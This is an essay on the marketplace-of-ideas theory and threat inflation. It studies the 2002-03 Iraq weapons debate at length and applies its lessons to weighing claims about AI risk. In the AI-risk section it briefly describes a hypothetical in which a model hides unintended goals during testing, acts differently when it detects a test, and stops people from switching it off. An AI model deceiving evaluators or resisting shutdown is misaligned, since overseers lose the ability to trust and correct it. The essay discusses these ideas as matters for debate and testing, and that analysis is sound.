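# Do warnings about AI risk meet expert rebuttal? The marketplace of ideas from the Iraq War to frontier AI

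## What the marketplace of ideas is supposed to do

The marketplace of ideas is the theory that open debate weeds out false claims because rivals can examine and answer them. Lawyers use it to defend freedom of speech, and political scientists have used it to explain why democracies should be harder than dictatorships to talk into a needless war. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that the marketplace failed in the United States in 2002–03, when the government won support for invading Iraq with claims that people inside and outside government already had the information to debunk.

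Claims about artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. Some researchers and company heads warn that AI could lead to human extinction, others dismiss the idea, and hardly anyone in the audience can check who is right. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The dispute concerns AI models, programs that learn from huge amounts of data to write text and computer code and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models. A lab publishes the results of its own tests of a model in a system card. Independent evaluators, such as the research organization METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test some models.

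Whether qualified people contest warnings about AI risk, and whether their objections make a difference, depends on certain conditions. Writers on free speech and on war worked out these conditions while thinking about other subjects.

### Mill and Holmes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He reckoned that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge at all, and the hundredth is only somewhat better. People can still correct their mistakes, but they need argument as well as experience, because it is seldom obvious what the facts mean. Mill concluded that it is reasonable to treat an opinion as true for practical purposes if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to.

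Mill claimed less for this procedure than his admirers sometimes do. He wrote that even when a belief has survived every challenge, its holders are still "far enough from certainty". He also called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. Truth's one real advantage, he thought, is that people keep rediscovering a true opinion until it surfaces at a time when nobody can stamp it out, which can take centuries.

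The market came in with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. According to the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*, a group of Russian immigrants had handed out leaflets against the sending of American troops after the Russian Revolution, and in 1919 the Supreme Court upheld their twenty-year prison sentences. Holmes dissented. The best test of truth, he wrote, is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". (The phrase "market place of ideas" came later, from Justice William O. Douglas in 1953.)

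Holmes's version is bolder than Mill's but weaker. Mill thought a belief earns trust by surviving attack, whereas Holmes thought it earns trust by winning acceptance, which it can do without ever meeting a serious attack. Holmes did recognize that correction takes time, and he allowed the state to restrict speech when the danger is too immediate to wait safely for better arguments to prevail.

### Why democracies should catch false alarms

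In security studies, as Kaufmann explains the theory, a majority needs the support of the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of opinion. That voter bears the burdens of a war and so has good reason to look hard at arguments for starting one. Open debate exposes those arguments to scrutiny, and bad ones lose votes. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, adds that leaders who expect hostile scrutiny may never propose the policy at all.

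Public scrutiny ought to stop what the political scientist Jack Snyder calls myths of empire, which are claims in favour of expansion that would lose their credibility under rigorous, disinterested examination. *Imperial Temptations* (Snyder, 2003) lists several that recur from one empire to the next, including that the attacker has the advantage, that threats win friends, and that one small defeat will topple everything else like dominoes. Snyder credits democracies with a better record of recovering from overexpansion. Britain repaired relations with France and Russia after the Boer War had drained its treasury, and the United States pulled back after Vietnam.

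Kaufmann notes that Snyder claims only that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience has exposed them. The median-voter reasoning implies the stronger claim that debate catches many errors beforehand. The difference matters a good deal for existential risk, because a country can learn from a lost war but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. If the danger is real, debate has to identify it in advance. If the danger is imaginary, few of those who fear it will change their minds because it hasn't arrived by a given year.

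The Cato chapter expresses doubt that the market works even in ordinary security policy. Finding out the truth about a distant threat takes more effort than it is worth to most citizens, so they sensibly stay ignorant and choose whose story to believe. Rival interests sometimes correct each other. For example, an air force that fears for its budget may expose the army's exaggerations about an enemy. But when a false claim harms no organized group, nobody has much reason to challenge it.

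### Non-evaluation

Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, called this breakdown non-evaluation. Those in power ignore or suppress assessments that contradict them, and use their hold on public attention to drown out critics elsewhere. *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (Van Evera, 2002) starts from Aaron Wildavsky's finding that honest evaluation within an organization leads to change, which threatens the jobs and standing of the people in charge. Those same people decide what happens to the evaluators. Van Evera compares the result to an auto-immune disease of the brain. He argues that whole societies also suffer from non-evaluation, because the universities, newspapers and experts who assess policy are usually weaker than the people whose policy they assess.

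In 1941 a Japanese colonel came back from the United States and reported that American industry vastly outmatched Japan's, and the chief of staff burned the report. More often, officials avoid unwelcome findings by declining to commission a study, because they can imagine how its results would look in the *New York Times*.

Germany's decision in 1917 to begin unlimited submarine warfare is among Van Evera's fullest cases. The navy knew that the campaign would bring the United States into the war, but promised that Britain would surrender within five months. It assumed that the British would not think of sailing their merchant ships in convoys, and it left British food stocks out of its calculations, though neutral sources put them at about a year's supply. The head of the navy office, Eduard von Capelle, rated the military importance of American intervention at "zero, zero, zero". The chancellor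 never examined the navy's figures. Van Evera concludes that Germany probably lost the war because of the decision.

In Berlin, a reassurance went unexamined. A marketplace failure is any debate in which evidence against a false claim exists but does not change what the public or decision-makers believe. In a reverse marketplace failure, people dismiss or play down a real danger. Van Evera's lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, list both exaggerating and underestimating the hostility of others as causes of war.

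According to the Cato chapter, governments overreact to a threat when the response would greatly benefit a few groups and cost everyone else a little. They may hardly react when it would cost a few groups a lot and benefit everyone a little. Strict rules on frontier AI look more like the second case, since a handful of companies would bear most of the cost. Underreaction therefore seems more likely, but this is a weak guess because people can also gain money or influence from a warning.

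### When a warning counts as inflated

Kaufmann separates threat inflation from ordinary caution by four marks, any one of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond the range disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case claims about facts that have little to do with one another;
- double standards for evidence, so that alarming reports pass an easier test than reassuring ones;
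- circular reasoning, as when American officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

An argument that assumes the worst on every point is suspicious because unrelated facts seldom all turn out badly. Snyder noticed the same habit in advocates of empire, who treated every consideration as a reason to attack.

The Cato chapter defines threat inflation more loosely, as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker lies. Its example is someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the speaker has left out how likely an avalanche is on that slope. The chapter concedes that prudent warning and inflation can be hard to tell apart, especially when warning people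 is the speaker's job, as it is for many AI safety researchers.

Kaufmann's plausibility test is hard to apply to AI. It assumes disinterested experts whose views fall within a fairly narrow range. Many of the best-informed people on AI earn their living from the technology, and if informed opinion runs from "negligible" to "likely", almost nothing lies outside the range. The other three marks are more useful because an outsider can look for them in how a person argues without knowing whether the danger is real.

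A belief can't be tested if its holder counts every result as support for it. One person might take bad behaviour by a model in a safety test as proof of danger, and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding something. Another might take each failed task as proof that models are stupid, and each success as proof that the answer was in the training data. Models might conceal things, and test answers do leak, but each explanation needs its own evidence before anyone uses it to dismiss an unwelcome result.

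### Counter-expertise

An open invitation to refute a belief achieves little if nobody able to refute it comes forward, and Mill complained in *On Liberty* that social stigma kept many dissenters silent. Counter-expertise means people with the knowledge, evidence, independence and audience needed to contest an expert claim. These four requirements closely match Van Evera's conditions for good evaluation, though he does not list them himself, and his cases show how a debate fails when any one is missing.

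A critic's knowledge depends partly on the state of the science. Van Evera finds that evaluation works best where it can draw on a mature field, as it did with smoking and cancer and with ozone-destroying chemicals. Such fields have proven methods, and their results are hard to dismiss. In a young field, such as forecasting the behaviour of AI systems more powerful than any that exist, even clever and well-read critics may have no accepted way to show that a claim is wrong.

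Critics also need access to evidence. Before the Passchendaele offensive of 1917, the British cabinet tried to assess General Haig's plan, but Haig concealed both the strength of the Germans and the fact that his own intelligence staff had advised against attacking. The ministers had the authority to stop him but lacked these facts. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which the party making a claim holds evidence that its critics cannot see. The Cato chapter argues that security debates are especially prone to it, since few people outside government have the means to find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles. A frontier lab has a similar advantage because it holds the model, the training records and any test results it has chosen not to publish.

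Critics who know the subject and have the evidence may still have too much to lose by speaking. Snyder recounts that in imperial Japan, a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' case, and its experts were thanked for their analysis and then lost their jobs. Milder pressure can also silence critics. Van Evera describes American companies that stopped using investment houses whose analysts rated the companies' shares poorly, so analysts almost never advised anyone to sell. Mill argued that people might as well be imprisoned as shut out of earning a living. Sometimes experts must also give up their independence to gain access to information. Scientists who join a confidential government advisory board can see secrets but give up the right to discuss them in public.

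Expert criticism may not reach the people who need it. Bernard Fall, a renowned authority on Vietnam, taught in Washington in the 1960s, but for years the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, did not know his work. Published criticism can also get lost among competing claims. After 1918 the German government paid for hundreds of studies that denied its responsibility for the First World War, and they drowned out the serious ones. Manufactured doubt, scepticism that an interested party pays for to delay action, relies on the same effect. Limited competition among news outlets does not necessarily help. According to adambrown.info's notes on Snyder's *From Voting to Violence*, a partial monopoly over the media may mislead people more than a complete one, because they discount an obvious state mouthpiece but trust a press that looks half free.

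### What a failed debate proves

The quality of a debate does not settle whether a threat is real. In 1961 the Indian government purged officers who warned that China would resist its advances in the Himalayas, which made the debate a sham even though the danger was real. A warning that nobody examined can also be correct, by luck or because the person who gave it knew something.

Open debate does not guarantee correct beliefs either. Kaufmann records that before weapons inspections resumed in late 2002, many experts thought Iraq probably had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. It now appears that none had got beyond planning since 1991. The experts' view was reasonable given the poor evidence they had, and more discussion of the same evidence would not have corrected it. Listeners can use the quality of a debate to judge how much weight the prevailing belief deserves. A bad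 debate is a reason to trust that belief less and go back to the evidence, but not a reason to adopt the opposite belief.

### Four kinds of claim about AI risk

People who argue about AI risk make at least four kinds of claims, and each kind calls for a different test against the evidence.

Claims about what a model can do now are the easiest to check. If a lab announces that its model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, someone can test it on one. The tester has to report which safeguards were on, what tools and starting access the model had, and how many attempts it made. One clean success shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failures may show only that the testers set it up badly. Outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the model, which is the requirement most likely to be missing.

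A forecast, such as that models will do most AI research by 2030, can be tested when the date arrives, provided the forecaster defined "most" beforehand. Until then, critics can look at the forecaster's earlier predictions and at whether the trend behind the forecast still holds. A forecast that says only that AI will be "transformative" or will arrive "soon" can never be proven wrong. Even a precise forecast may be tested too late to help the people who had to decide whether to act on it.

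Other claims describe how a catastrophe would happen. In one common account, training gives a model goals its makers did not intend, the model hides them during testing, people hand it control of important systems, and it uses that control to stop anyone from switching it off. Nobody can run the whole sequence as an experiment, but researchers can test single steps, such as whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and critics can ask whether each step follows from the one before. Refuting a step rules out that account but leaves other ways a catastrophe could happen. Reproducing a step in a laboratory shows that it is possible, but not that it would happen outside the laboratory.

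The hardest claims to test are about how probable the catastrophe is. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the first person will have given survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. After decades of waiting, the evidence would favour the second by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1.

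Critics can still ask where the number came from. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, once the previous ones have happened, arrives at 33 percent for that route, while someone who gives each step 50 percent arrives at 3 percent. Moderate disagreements about single steps produce this tenfold difference, and experiments can test some of those steps. Anyone who moves straight from a hacking test to the odds of extinction, or from a model's silly mistake to the conclusion that there is nothing to fear, leaves out the steps in between that a critic could have examined.

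## The Iraq weapons debate of 2002–03 as a case study

President George W. Bush's administration began its public campaign for war against Iraq in the summer of 2002, and American troops invaded in March 2003. Officials made four main claims: that Saddam Hussein was too reckless for threats of retaliation to reliably deter him from attacking Americans, that he was working with al-Qaeda and had helped with the attacks of September 11, 2001, that he would soon have a nuclear weapon, and that he already had chemical and biological weapons. Kaufmann asks what evidence people had against each claim before the war, and the answer varies a good deal.

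### Four claims and the evidence against them

Before 2002, few American experts doubted that the United States could deter Iraq, as it deterred other mid-sized states. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be "unusable", because using them would bring "national obliteration". In October 2002, the intelligence agencies still thought an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States was unlikely. Officials who disagreed never explained why Hussein, even with nuclear weapons, would ignore America's power to retaliate.

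The alleged link between Iraq and September 11 came from a single Czech informant, who reported that one of the hijackers, Mohammed Atta, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. Czech intelligence did not trust the informant. The FBI and the CIA had evidence that Atta was in Virginia at the time, and concluded that the meeting never happened. Vice President Dick Cheney still called the report credible in September 2002. Officials also cited the militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi and his ties to Ansar al-Islam, an Islamist group in northern Iraq. But Ansar sought to overthrow Hussein and operated in territory he did not control.

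Bush said that Iraq had been six months away from a nuclear bomb around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had concluded that Iraq was then at least eighteen months, and probably four or five years, from making enough enriched uranium for one. Iraq had finished 8 of the 90 separators for its first enrichment plant and 1 of the 120 centrifuges for a trial of another method. The inspectors then dismantled the programme. In autumn 2002 the CIA thought Iraq would need four to eight years to produce the material for a weapon, and the British government thought it could not do so while sanctions remained effective. Bush nevertheless told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Documents that supposedly proved a deal with Niger were crude forgeries, one in the name of a minister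 who had been out of office for eleven years.

The case against the chemical and biological weapons claims was much weaker, and many experts suspected, with reason, that Iraq had such weapons. The war-studies scholar Lawrence Freedman notes in *War in Iraq* (2004) that people who assumed in the 1990s that Iraq had more weapons than it declared "were rarely proved wrong". Officials erred by claiming to be certain. While Bush was stating as fact that Iraq had chemical weapons, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was reporting that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing any.

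Kaufmann concluded that the information to debunk nearly all the claims already existed. That conclusion therefore fits the nuclear and al-Qaeda claims best, and the chemical and biological ones least.

### The aluminium tubes

One dispute within the nuclear argument was over aluminium tubes, which engineers could measure. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-spinning tube. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. In April the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had little use except in centrifuges.

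The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Within a month its analysts had found another use for the tubes. Iraq had been buying similar ones since the 1980s to make an 81-millimetre rocket, and inspectors had found some 66,000 of them at one factory in 1996. The analysts pointed out that the walls were more than three times too thick for a centrifuge and that the tubes were about half as wide as the machine Iraq had tested before the Gulf War. The tubes also had a coating that protects rockets from the weather but serves no purpose in a centrifuge. Kaufmann puts the order at 120,000 tubes, while the Energy Department estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 would have been enough to make material for two bombs a year. Nobody could find evidence that Iraq was buying the bearings and end caps that so many centrifuges would need.

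The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than a rocket requires and was paying a high price for them. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* gives a reply to each point. Inexperienced engineers copying a foreign rocket may well ask for more precision than they need, because they do not know which measurements matter. On price, the Energy Department asked an American manufacturer for a quote and got a higher figure than the Iraqis had negotiated.

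The CIA was the centrifuge theory's chief advocate, although Kaufmann counts its analysts among the early doubters, and it took up the theory more than a year before the White House began its campaign. The tubes are therefore less an example of politicians overruling their spies than of one agency persisting in a mistake despite objections from another, the Energy Department, that knew more about the subject. The Energy Department's analysts still believed on other grounds that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the centrifuge theory and that conclusion. Someone who accepted everything the centrifuge experts said about the tubes could still have feared an Iraqi bomb.

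In *Now They Tell Us* (2004), the journalist Michael Massing reconstructed how newspapers handled the dispute. On 8 September 2002, Judith Miller and Michael Gordon reported in the lead story of the *New York Times*, citing officials, that Iraq was hunting for bomb parts and had tried to buy tubes for centrifuges. That morning Cheney, Rice and two other senior officials cited the story on television. Rice told viewers that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

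David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, knew that many specialists disagreed. He did believe that Hussein possessed banned weapons, and he wanted strict measures against him. Albright spoke at length with Miller several times and expected the paper to report the experts' doubts. Five days after the first story, the *Times* mentioned a debate in the sixth paragraph of an article, then quoted a senior official's assurance that "This is a footnote, not a split." Albright then wrote his own report on the tubes, and the *Washington Post* covered it on page A18. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a chain of thirty-one newspapers, pursued the story harder than almost anyone, and in early October they quoted an enrichment expert who thought the tubes were too narrow and the metal too hard. But the chain owned no paper in Washington or New York, and few people in politics noticed.

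UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made the tubes a main focus of their work. They examined the tubes, interviewed the rocket engineers and matched design changes to changes in the orders. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were very unlikely to be for centrifuges and that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began thirteen days later. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee reached the same conclusion about the tubes in 2004, and that officials had played down dissent from the State and Energy Departments.

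The critics had the knowledge and the evidence, and several were willing to talk, but they lacked an audience. Albright's objections appeared in print some weeks before Congress voted, though only on page A18.

### What the public and Congress believed

By late 2002, between 70 and 90 percent of Americans told pollsters that Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Between 45 and 66 percent thought he had helped the September 11 attackers. In one poll, 69 percent believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which even the administration did not claim.

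Opinion on the war itself moved less than these figures might suggest. In the polls Kaufmann collects, support for an invasion fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent in August 2002, when the campaign got under way, then rose to 66 percent by March 2003. Officials won back some of the support that had existed just after September 11. That earlier support may have been soft, though. In March 2002, 67 percent favoured air strikes on Iraq but only 46 percent favoured sending ground troops. The share willing to invade without the UN or allies rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 45 percent in August and 55 percent the following March, so most of the increase came before the campaign was fully under way.

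Congress put up little resistance. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann, none of them questioned officials' claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. In October, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorize force, and many gave the nuclear threat as a main reason.

Kaufmann thinks the administration probably could not have won support for the war if the public and the opposition had understood how weak the evidence was. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, came close to agreeing in 2004. He acknowledged that Congress might not have authorized force if it had received correct information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

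People were also slow to change their minds after no weapons were found. A year after the invasion, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, and 36 percent believed that Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks. The evidence from that first year also counts against Snyder's modest version of the theory, in which democracies correct their errors soon after the event.

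### Control of the evidence

Kaufmann gives five causes for the failure, and the best documented is the government's control of intelligence. At the start of October 2002 the agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. Days later, just before the votes in Congress, the administration released part of it but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of these, the State Department's intelligence bureau declined to predict when Iraq would complete "activities it does not now see happening". The bureau also concluded that the tubes were not for nuclear use. The dissents stayed secret until July 2003, four months after the invasion. Kaufmann takes the July date from a report by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, which compared the agencies' assessments with what inspectors had found.

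Small cuts made the public version sound more certain than the secret one. In the secret text, the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before they guessed at its size. The public version included only the guess. Elsewhere it dropped the words "we judge", which turned opinions into statements of fact. The intelligence officer in charge later explained that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry. His colleagues feared that naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes would show Iraq which cover story Americans found believable. These explanations may be honest, but the cuts still misled readers, and an outsider had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

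The published version did include one sentence noting that some specialists thought Iraq wanted the tubes for conventional weapons. Knight Ridder's Jonathan Landay saw it, started making calls and found the enrichment expert, so even this brief published dissent gave a reporter a lead. Senators on the Intelligence Committee had asked for the estimate and could read the classified version, so concealment cannot fully explain how they voted.

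Officials were selective with other evidence as well. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had lied to them but had destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War. The administration quoted him on the lies but did not mention the destruction. It also publicized stories from defectors with ties to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall and that the administration was paying to collect the stories.

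Kaufmann adds, on weaker evidence, that senior officials coerced analysts into giving useful answers, and cites dozens of complaints, most of them anonymous. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that the Senate committee was divided over this claim. Some analysts did report pressure, especially over links with al-Qaeda, where officials repeatedly sent them back to search old reports for connections they might have missed. None reported changing a judgment because of it. Analysts may be reluctant to admit doing so, but the CIA's view of the tubes shows that an agency can reach a wrong but politically convenient conclusion without being pressured.

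### Changing the question

The most original part of Kaufmann's explanation is issue manipulation, which means winning a debate by changing which question it is about. The theory that voters will reject a needless war works best when they face a single question and have had time to form a view on it. When there are three or more options, what the majority wants may depend on who frames the choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that meets a few basic standards of fairness can always combine people's preferences among that many options into one consistent ranking.

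In a made-up country, 100 voters are deciding how to stop Iraq from threatening its neighbours. Forty favour removing Hussein and sixty favour containment, the policy of hemming him in with sanctions and the threat of force, so containment wins. Advocates of war then ask whether Hussein would attack America. Of the forty, 35 say yes, and so do 25 of the sixty. If people vote according to those answers, war wins 60 to 40. Twenty-five supporters of containment would then back war because they think the threat to America matters more, though no voter has changed their mind about the best way to protect Iraq's neighbours.

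The old majority's sixty supporters divide 25 to 35 on the new question, so its leaders offend 35 of them if they back the war and lose 25 if they oppose it. The war party loses only five. Kaufmann thinks the Democrats faced this choice in 2002. Voters may see what is going on, but it makes no difference, since anyone who believes an attack is coming will vote on that.

His historical example is American slavery. Between 1800 and 1856, the parties of commerce and industry won only two of fifteen presidential elections. They came to power in 1860 as the Republicans, after the main issue in politics had shifted from the economy to slavery, which divided northern and southern Democrats. Raising a new question need not be dishonest, and slavery surely deserved debate more than tariffs did. Fact-checkers can object only once somebody gives a false answer. The argument about AI could shift in the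 same way if people stopped asking whether a model is safe to release and began asking whether a rival country will build it first.

Kaufmann concedes that there is no evidence that officials planned their Iraq campaign in the model's terms, and no pollster seems to have asked whether Americans thought the United States could deter Hussein. The old majority may also have been weaker than the model requires. Freedman describes containment as breaking down from 1997, with the Security Council divided and smugglers undermining the sanctions. In a November 1998 poll, 70 percent of Americans said that any use of force should aim to overthrow Hussein, while 25 percent said it should aim to support the UN. This doesn't show that most Americans wanted an invasion, but it suggests that they weren't content with containment. The model fits politicians and foreign-policy experts, many of whom had supported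 containment, better than it fits the public.

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, was one of those experts. In 1999 he had written with two colleagues that there was no better alternative to containment. In 2002 he published *The Threatening Storm*, which called for an invasion and described Hussein as one of the most reckless leaders of modern history, even "inadvertently suicidal". Pollack convinced moderates and liberals who would not have taken Bush's word for it. At least ten members of Congress cited him in hearings to explain their support for war.

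Pollack based his portrait of Hussein on seven decisions between 1974 and 1993, and Kaufmann disputes his reading of every one. Hussein did misjudge Iran when he invaded it in 1980, but so did most of the world's major powers. He invaded Kuwait in 1990 after American officials, including the ambassador in Baghdad, had indicated that the United States took no side in the border dispute. (If so, the invasion is little evidence either way about whether threats could deter him, since nobody had made one.) The most revealing case is the Gulf War. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons after President George H. W. Bush had threatened "the strongest possible response" in a letter. Pollack replied that the same letter had warned against destroying Kuwait's oil wells, and Hussein burned them anyway. Kaufmann answers with the testimony of James Baker, then secretary of state, who understood the threat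 of revenge to cover only chemical attacks on American troops. On that reading, Hussein refrained from the one act for which Bush had threatened revenge.

Kaufmann's argument is stronger, but he published it a year after the invasion. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt had already reviewed Hussein's record in 2002 and concluded that the United States could contain him. Congress and the press therefore had two expert readings of the same history to choose from, and Pollack's spread much more widely. Part of its appeal was surely that he seemed to be arguing against his own side.

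### The authority of the White House

An authority advantage is the extra credibility a speaker gets from office or standing, regardless of the evidence. Kaufmann argues that Congress, the courts, unions and churches all have some authority in domestic politics, but that nobody can match the president in foreign policy. The president's advantage helped officials frame the debate around terrorism, and it left critics responding to one allegation after another with little chance to make their own case.

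It also helped them to discredit people who knew more than they did. On 16 March 2003, nine days after ElBaradei had reported to the Security Council, Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that his agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. Kaufmann judges that the IAEA had been more accurate than its alarmist critics since the 1980s. But Massing recalls that American analysts were shocked after the Gulf War to discover how far Iraq's nuclear effort had got, so Cheney's charge was not absurd on its face. Few viewers could have judged whether the IAEA or its critics had the better record, and many had already picked a side. In December 2002, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52 percent to 36.

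Some of the administration's case relied on careful wording that implied more than it stated. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the nineteen hijackers "this time armed by Saddam Hussein", without saying that Hussein had armed them the first time. In the same speech he attributed the African uranium story to the British government, after a White House aide had pressed a CIA expert into agreeing that the British had at least reported it. An expert could point out what such sentences did and did not claim, but most listeners came away with the impression rather than the exact words.

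An administration can also keep making a claim after others have refuted it. In January 2004, Vice President Cheney still spoke of "overwhelming evidence" of a connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda. That same month, Secretary of State Colin Powell admitted he had seen no concrete proof of one.

### Weak checks

The theory of the marketplace relies on opposition parties, the press and independent experts to answer a government's claims. The Democrats could not agree among themselves, and those with presidential ambitions feared looking soft. This weakened press coverage too, because reporters like to build a controversy around prominent opponents and had few to quote. Media scholars call this pattern indexing. Kaufmann suggests that reporters also feared losing access to officials, and that editors doubted whether Americans wanted to hear criticism of national policy. A *Times* editor told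 Massing that some reporters had relied so heavily on Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, that they were not going to write too critically about him.

FAIR, a media watchdog group, counted everyone who appeared on camera in stories about Iraq on four nightly news programmes from 30 January to 12 February 2003 (*In Iraq Crisis, Networks Are Megaphones for Official Views*, 2003). Just over half of the 393 sources were current or former American officials. Sixty-eight, or 17 percent, were sceptical of the war, but only 17 of those, about 4 percent of all sources, were American. The 17 included one senator, Edward Kennedy, eight people stopped in the street, and only one person who spoke for an anti-war organization. Yet in a CBS poll taken during those two weeks, 61 percent of Americans wanted to give the inspectors more time.

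FAIR, which campaigns for broader coverage, counted every French official as a sceptic regardless of what they said. It counted no UN employees as sceptics, though some inspectors spoke in favour of continuing their work. Counting all 34 UN sources as sceptics would raise the sceptics' share from 17 to 26 percent. The figure for sceptical Americans would hardly change, and it is more informative because viewers could easily discount an Iraqi minister. The count doesn't measure whether anyone examined the evidence. A retired general who favoured the war might have raised good questions about the tubes, while a passer-by who opposed it probably knew nothing about them.

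Academics seldom agree, and few independent experts produced a full critique. Even fewer got much attention, and when one did, a conservative think tank could supply another expert who said the opposite. Most people cannot tell which of two experts is better qualified or more impartial, so their opposing views cancelled each other out.

### September 11, and what one case can show

The shock of September 11 is the last of the five causes. After one enemy had killed thousands of Americans at home, it was easier to believe that another might, and frightened people are less critical of anyone who promises to protect them. Kaufmann is unsure whether the war depended on that shock. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, and if officials could still use them to argue for war, they might have been able to use some other crisis.

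The other four causes are ordinary features of American government, so he expects that such failures could happen again, though he does not claim to know how often. More such wars are likely if Iraq was typical, but there may be little to worry about if it was an exception, unless American debate is getting worse in some way that nobody yet understands. To find out which it was, researchers would have to compare cases in which threat inflation worked with cases in which it failed, and include dictatorships and democracies with weaker executives, such as Britain. They would also need other cases to tell how much each cause contributed, since all five were present in 2002.

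In the meantime, Kaufmann proposes one reform: making it harder for political leaders to interfere with intelligence analysis. The government could appoint fewer political figures to the agencies, as Britain does, and give the head of the CIA a longer term, closer to the FBI director's ten years. He calls this a start on one part of the problem. It would not have helped with the tubes, because the CIA made that mistake on its own and the people who knew better worked in another department. Publishing the Energy Department's dissent under the department's name in October 2002, before Congress voted, would have done more.

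## Other explanations of the Iraq failure

Kaufmann thought the public would probably have rejected the war had it understood how weak the evidence was. Several scholars disagree, and the dispute matters beyond Iraq. Publishing the evidence would have been a remedy if Americans went wrong because officials withheld it, but it would have done little if opponents dared not speak or nobody would have listened.

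### Opponents without usable arguments

In a 2005 letter to *International Security*, which had published Kaufmann's article, the political scientist Ronald Krebs argued that once the administration had decided on war, its opponents could not win, because September 11 had taken away their best arguments. Daniel Nexon quotes the letter at length in *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva.

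Krebs starts from the psychology of terrorism. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall something similar, and they overrate dangers they cannot control. Strong emotion also makes them focus on what could happen rather than on how likely it is. Even officials thought an Iraqi attack on the American mainland was unlikely, but after September 11 the public found it plausible. Krebs thinks only a small share of the public was terrified, and people that afraid tend to avoid risks, including foreign wars.

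He then explains why each reply open to the Democrats was weak. They could call Saddam Hussein a minor figure, but both parties had treated him as a serious threat for years. They could say that the United States could deter him, but Pollack's book and the alleged link to al-Qaeda weakened that argument. They could say that Iraq was probably not building a bomb, but the possibility that it was building one mattered more. They could propose concentrating on al-Qaeda or on loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, but officials were predicting that Iraqis would welcome the troops, so the country seemed able to do that and fight the war too. Most Democrats who might have opposed the war went along with it, though the administration had not convinced them.

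Krebs calls this rhetorical coercion. One side wins without persuading the other, by leaving it nothing to say that an audience will accept. He and Jennifer Lobasz developed the idea in a 2007 article. As Rodger Payne summarizes it in *Patriot games* (Duck of Minerva, 2008), the administration had fixed the meaning of September 11 as part of a war on terror, and opponents had to argue within that description. A senator who had agreed that the country was at war with terror could hardly object to attacking a government that supposedly helped terrorists. The article put more weight than the letter on the official interpretation of the attacks, and less on the attacks themselves. On the article's account, the time to object was the autumn of 2001, when the description was new.

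Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, offer competing explanations of the same events, and the polls Kaufmann had already collected favour his side. Many Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons. This was a factual error that accurate information might have corrected, not a fixation on a remote possibility. Support for an invasion had dropped to about half by August 2002, so the shock of the attacks was not enough to sustain it. In February 2003, most Americans wanted to give the inspectors more time, which people could argue for without denying that Iraq might have a bomb, although Congress had already voted by then.

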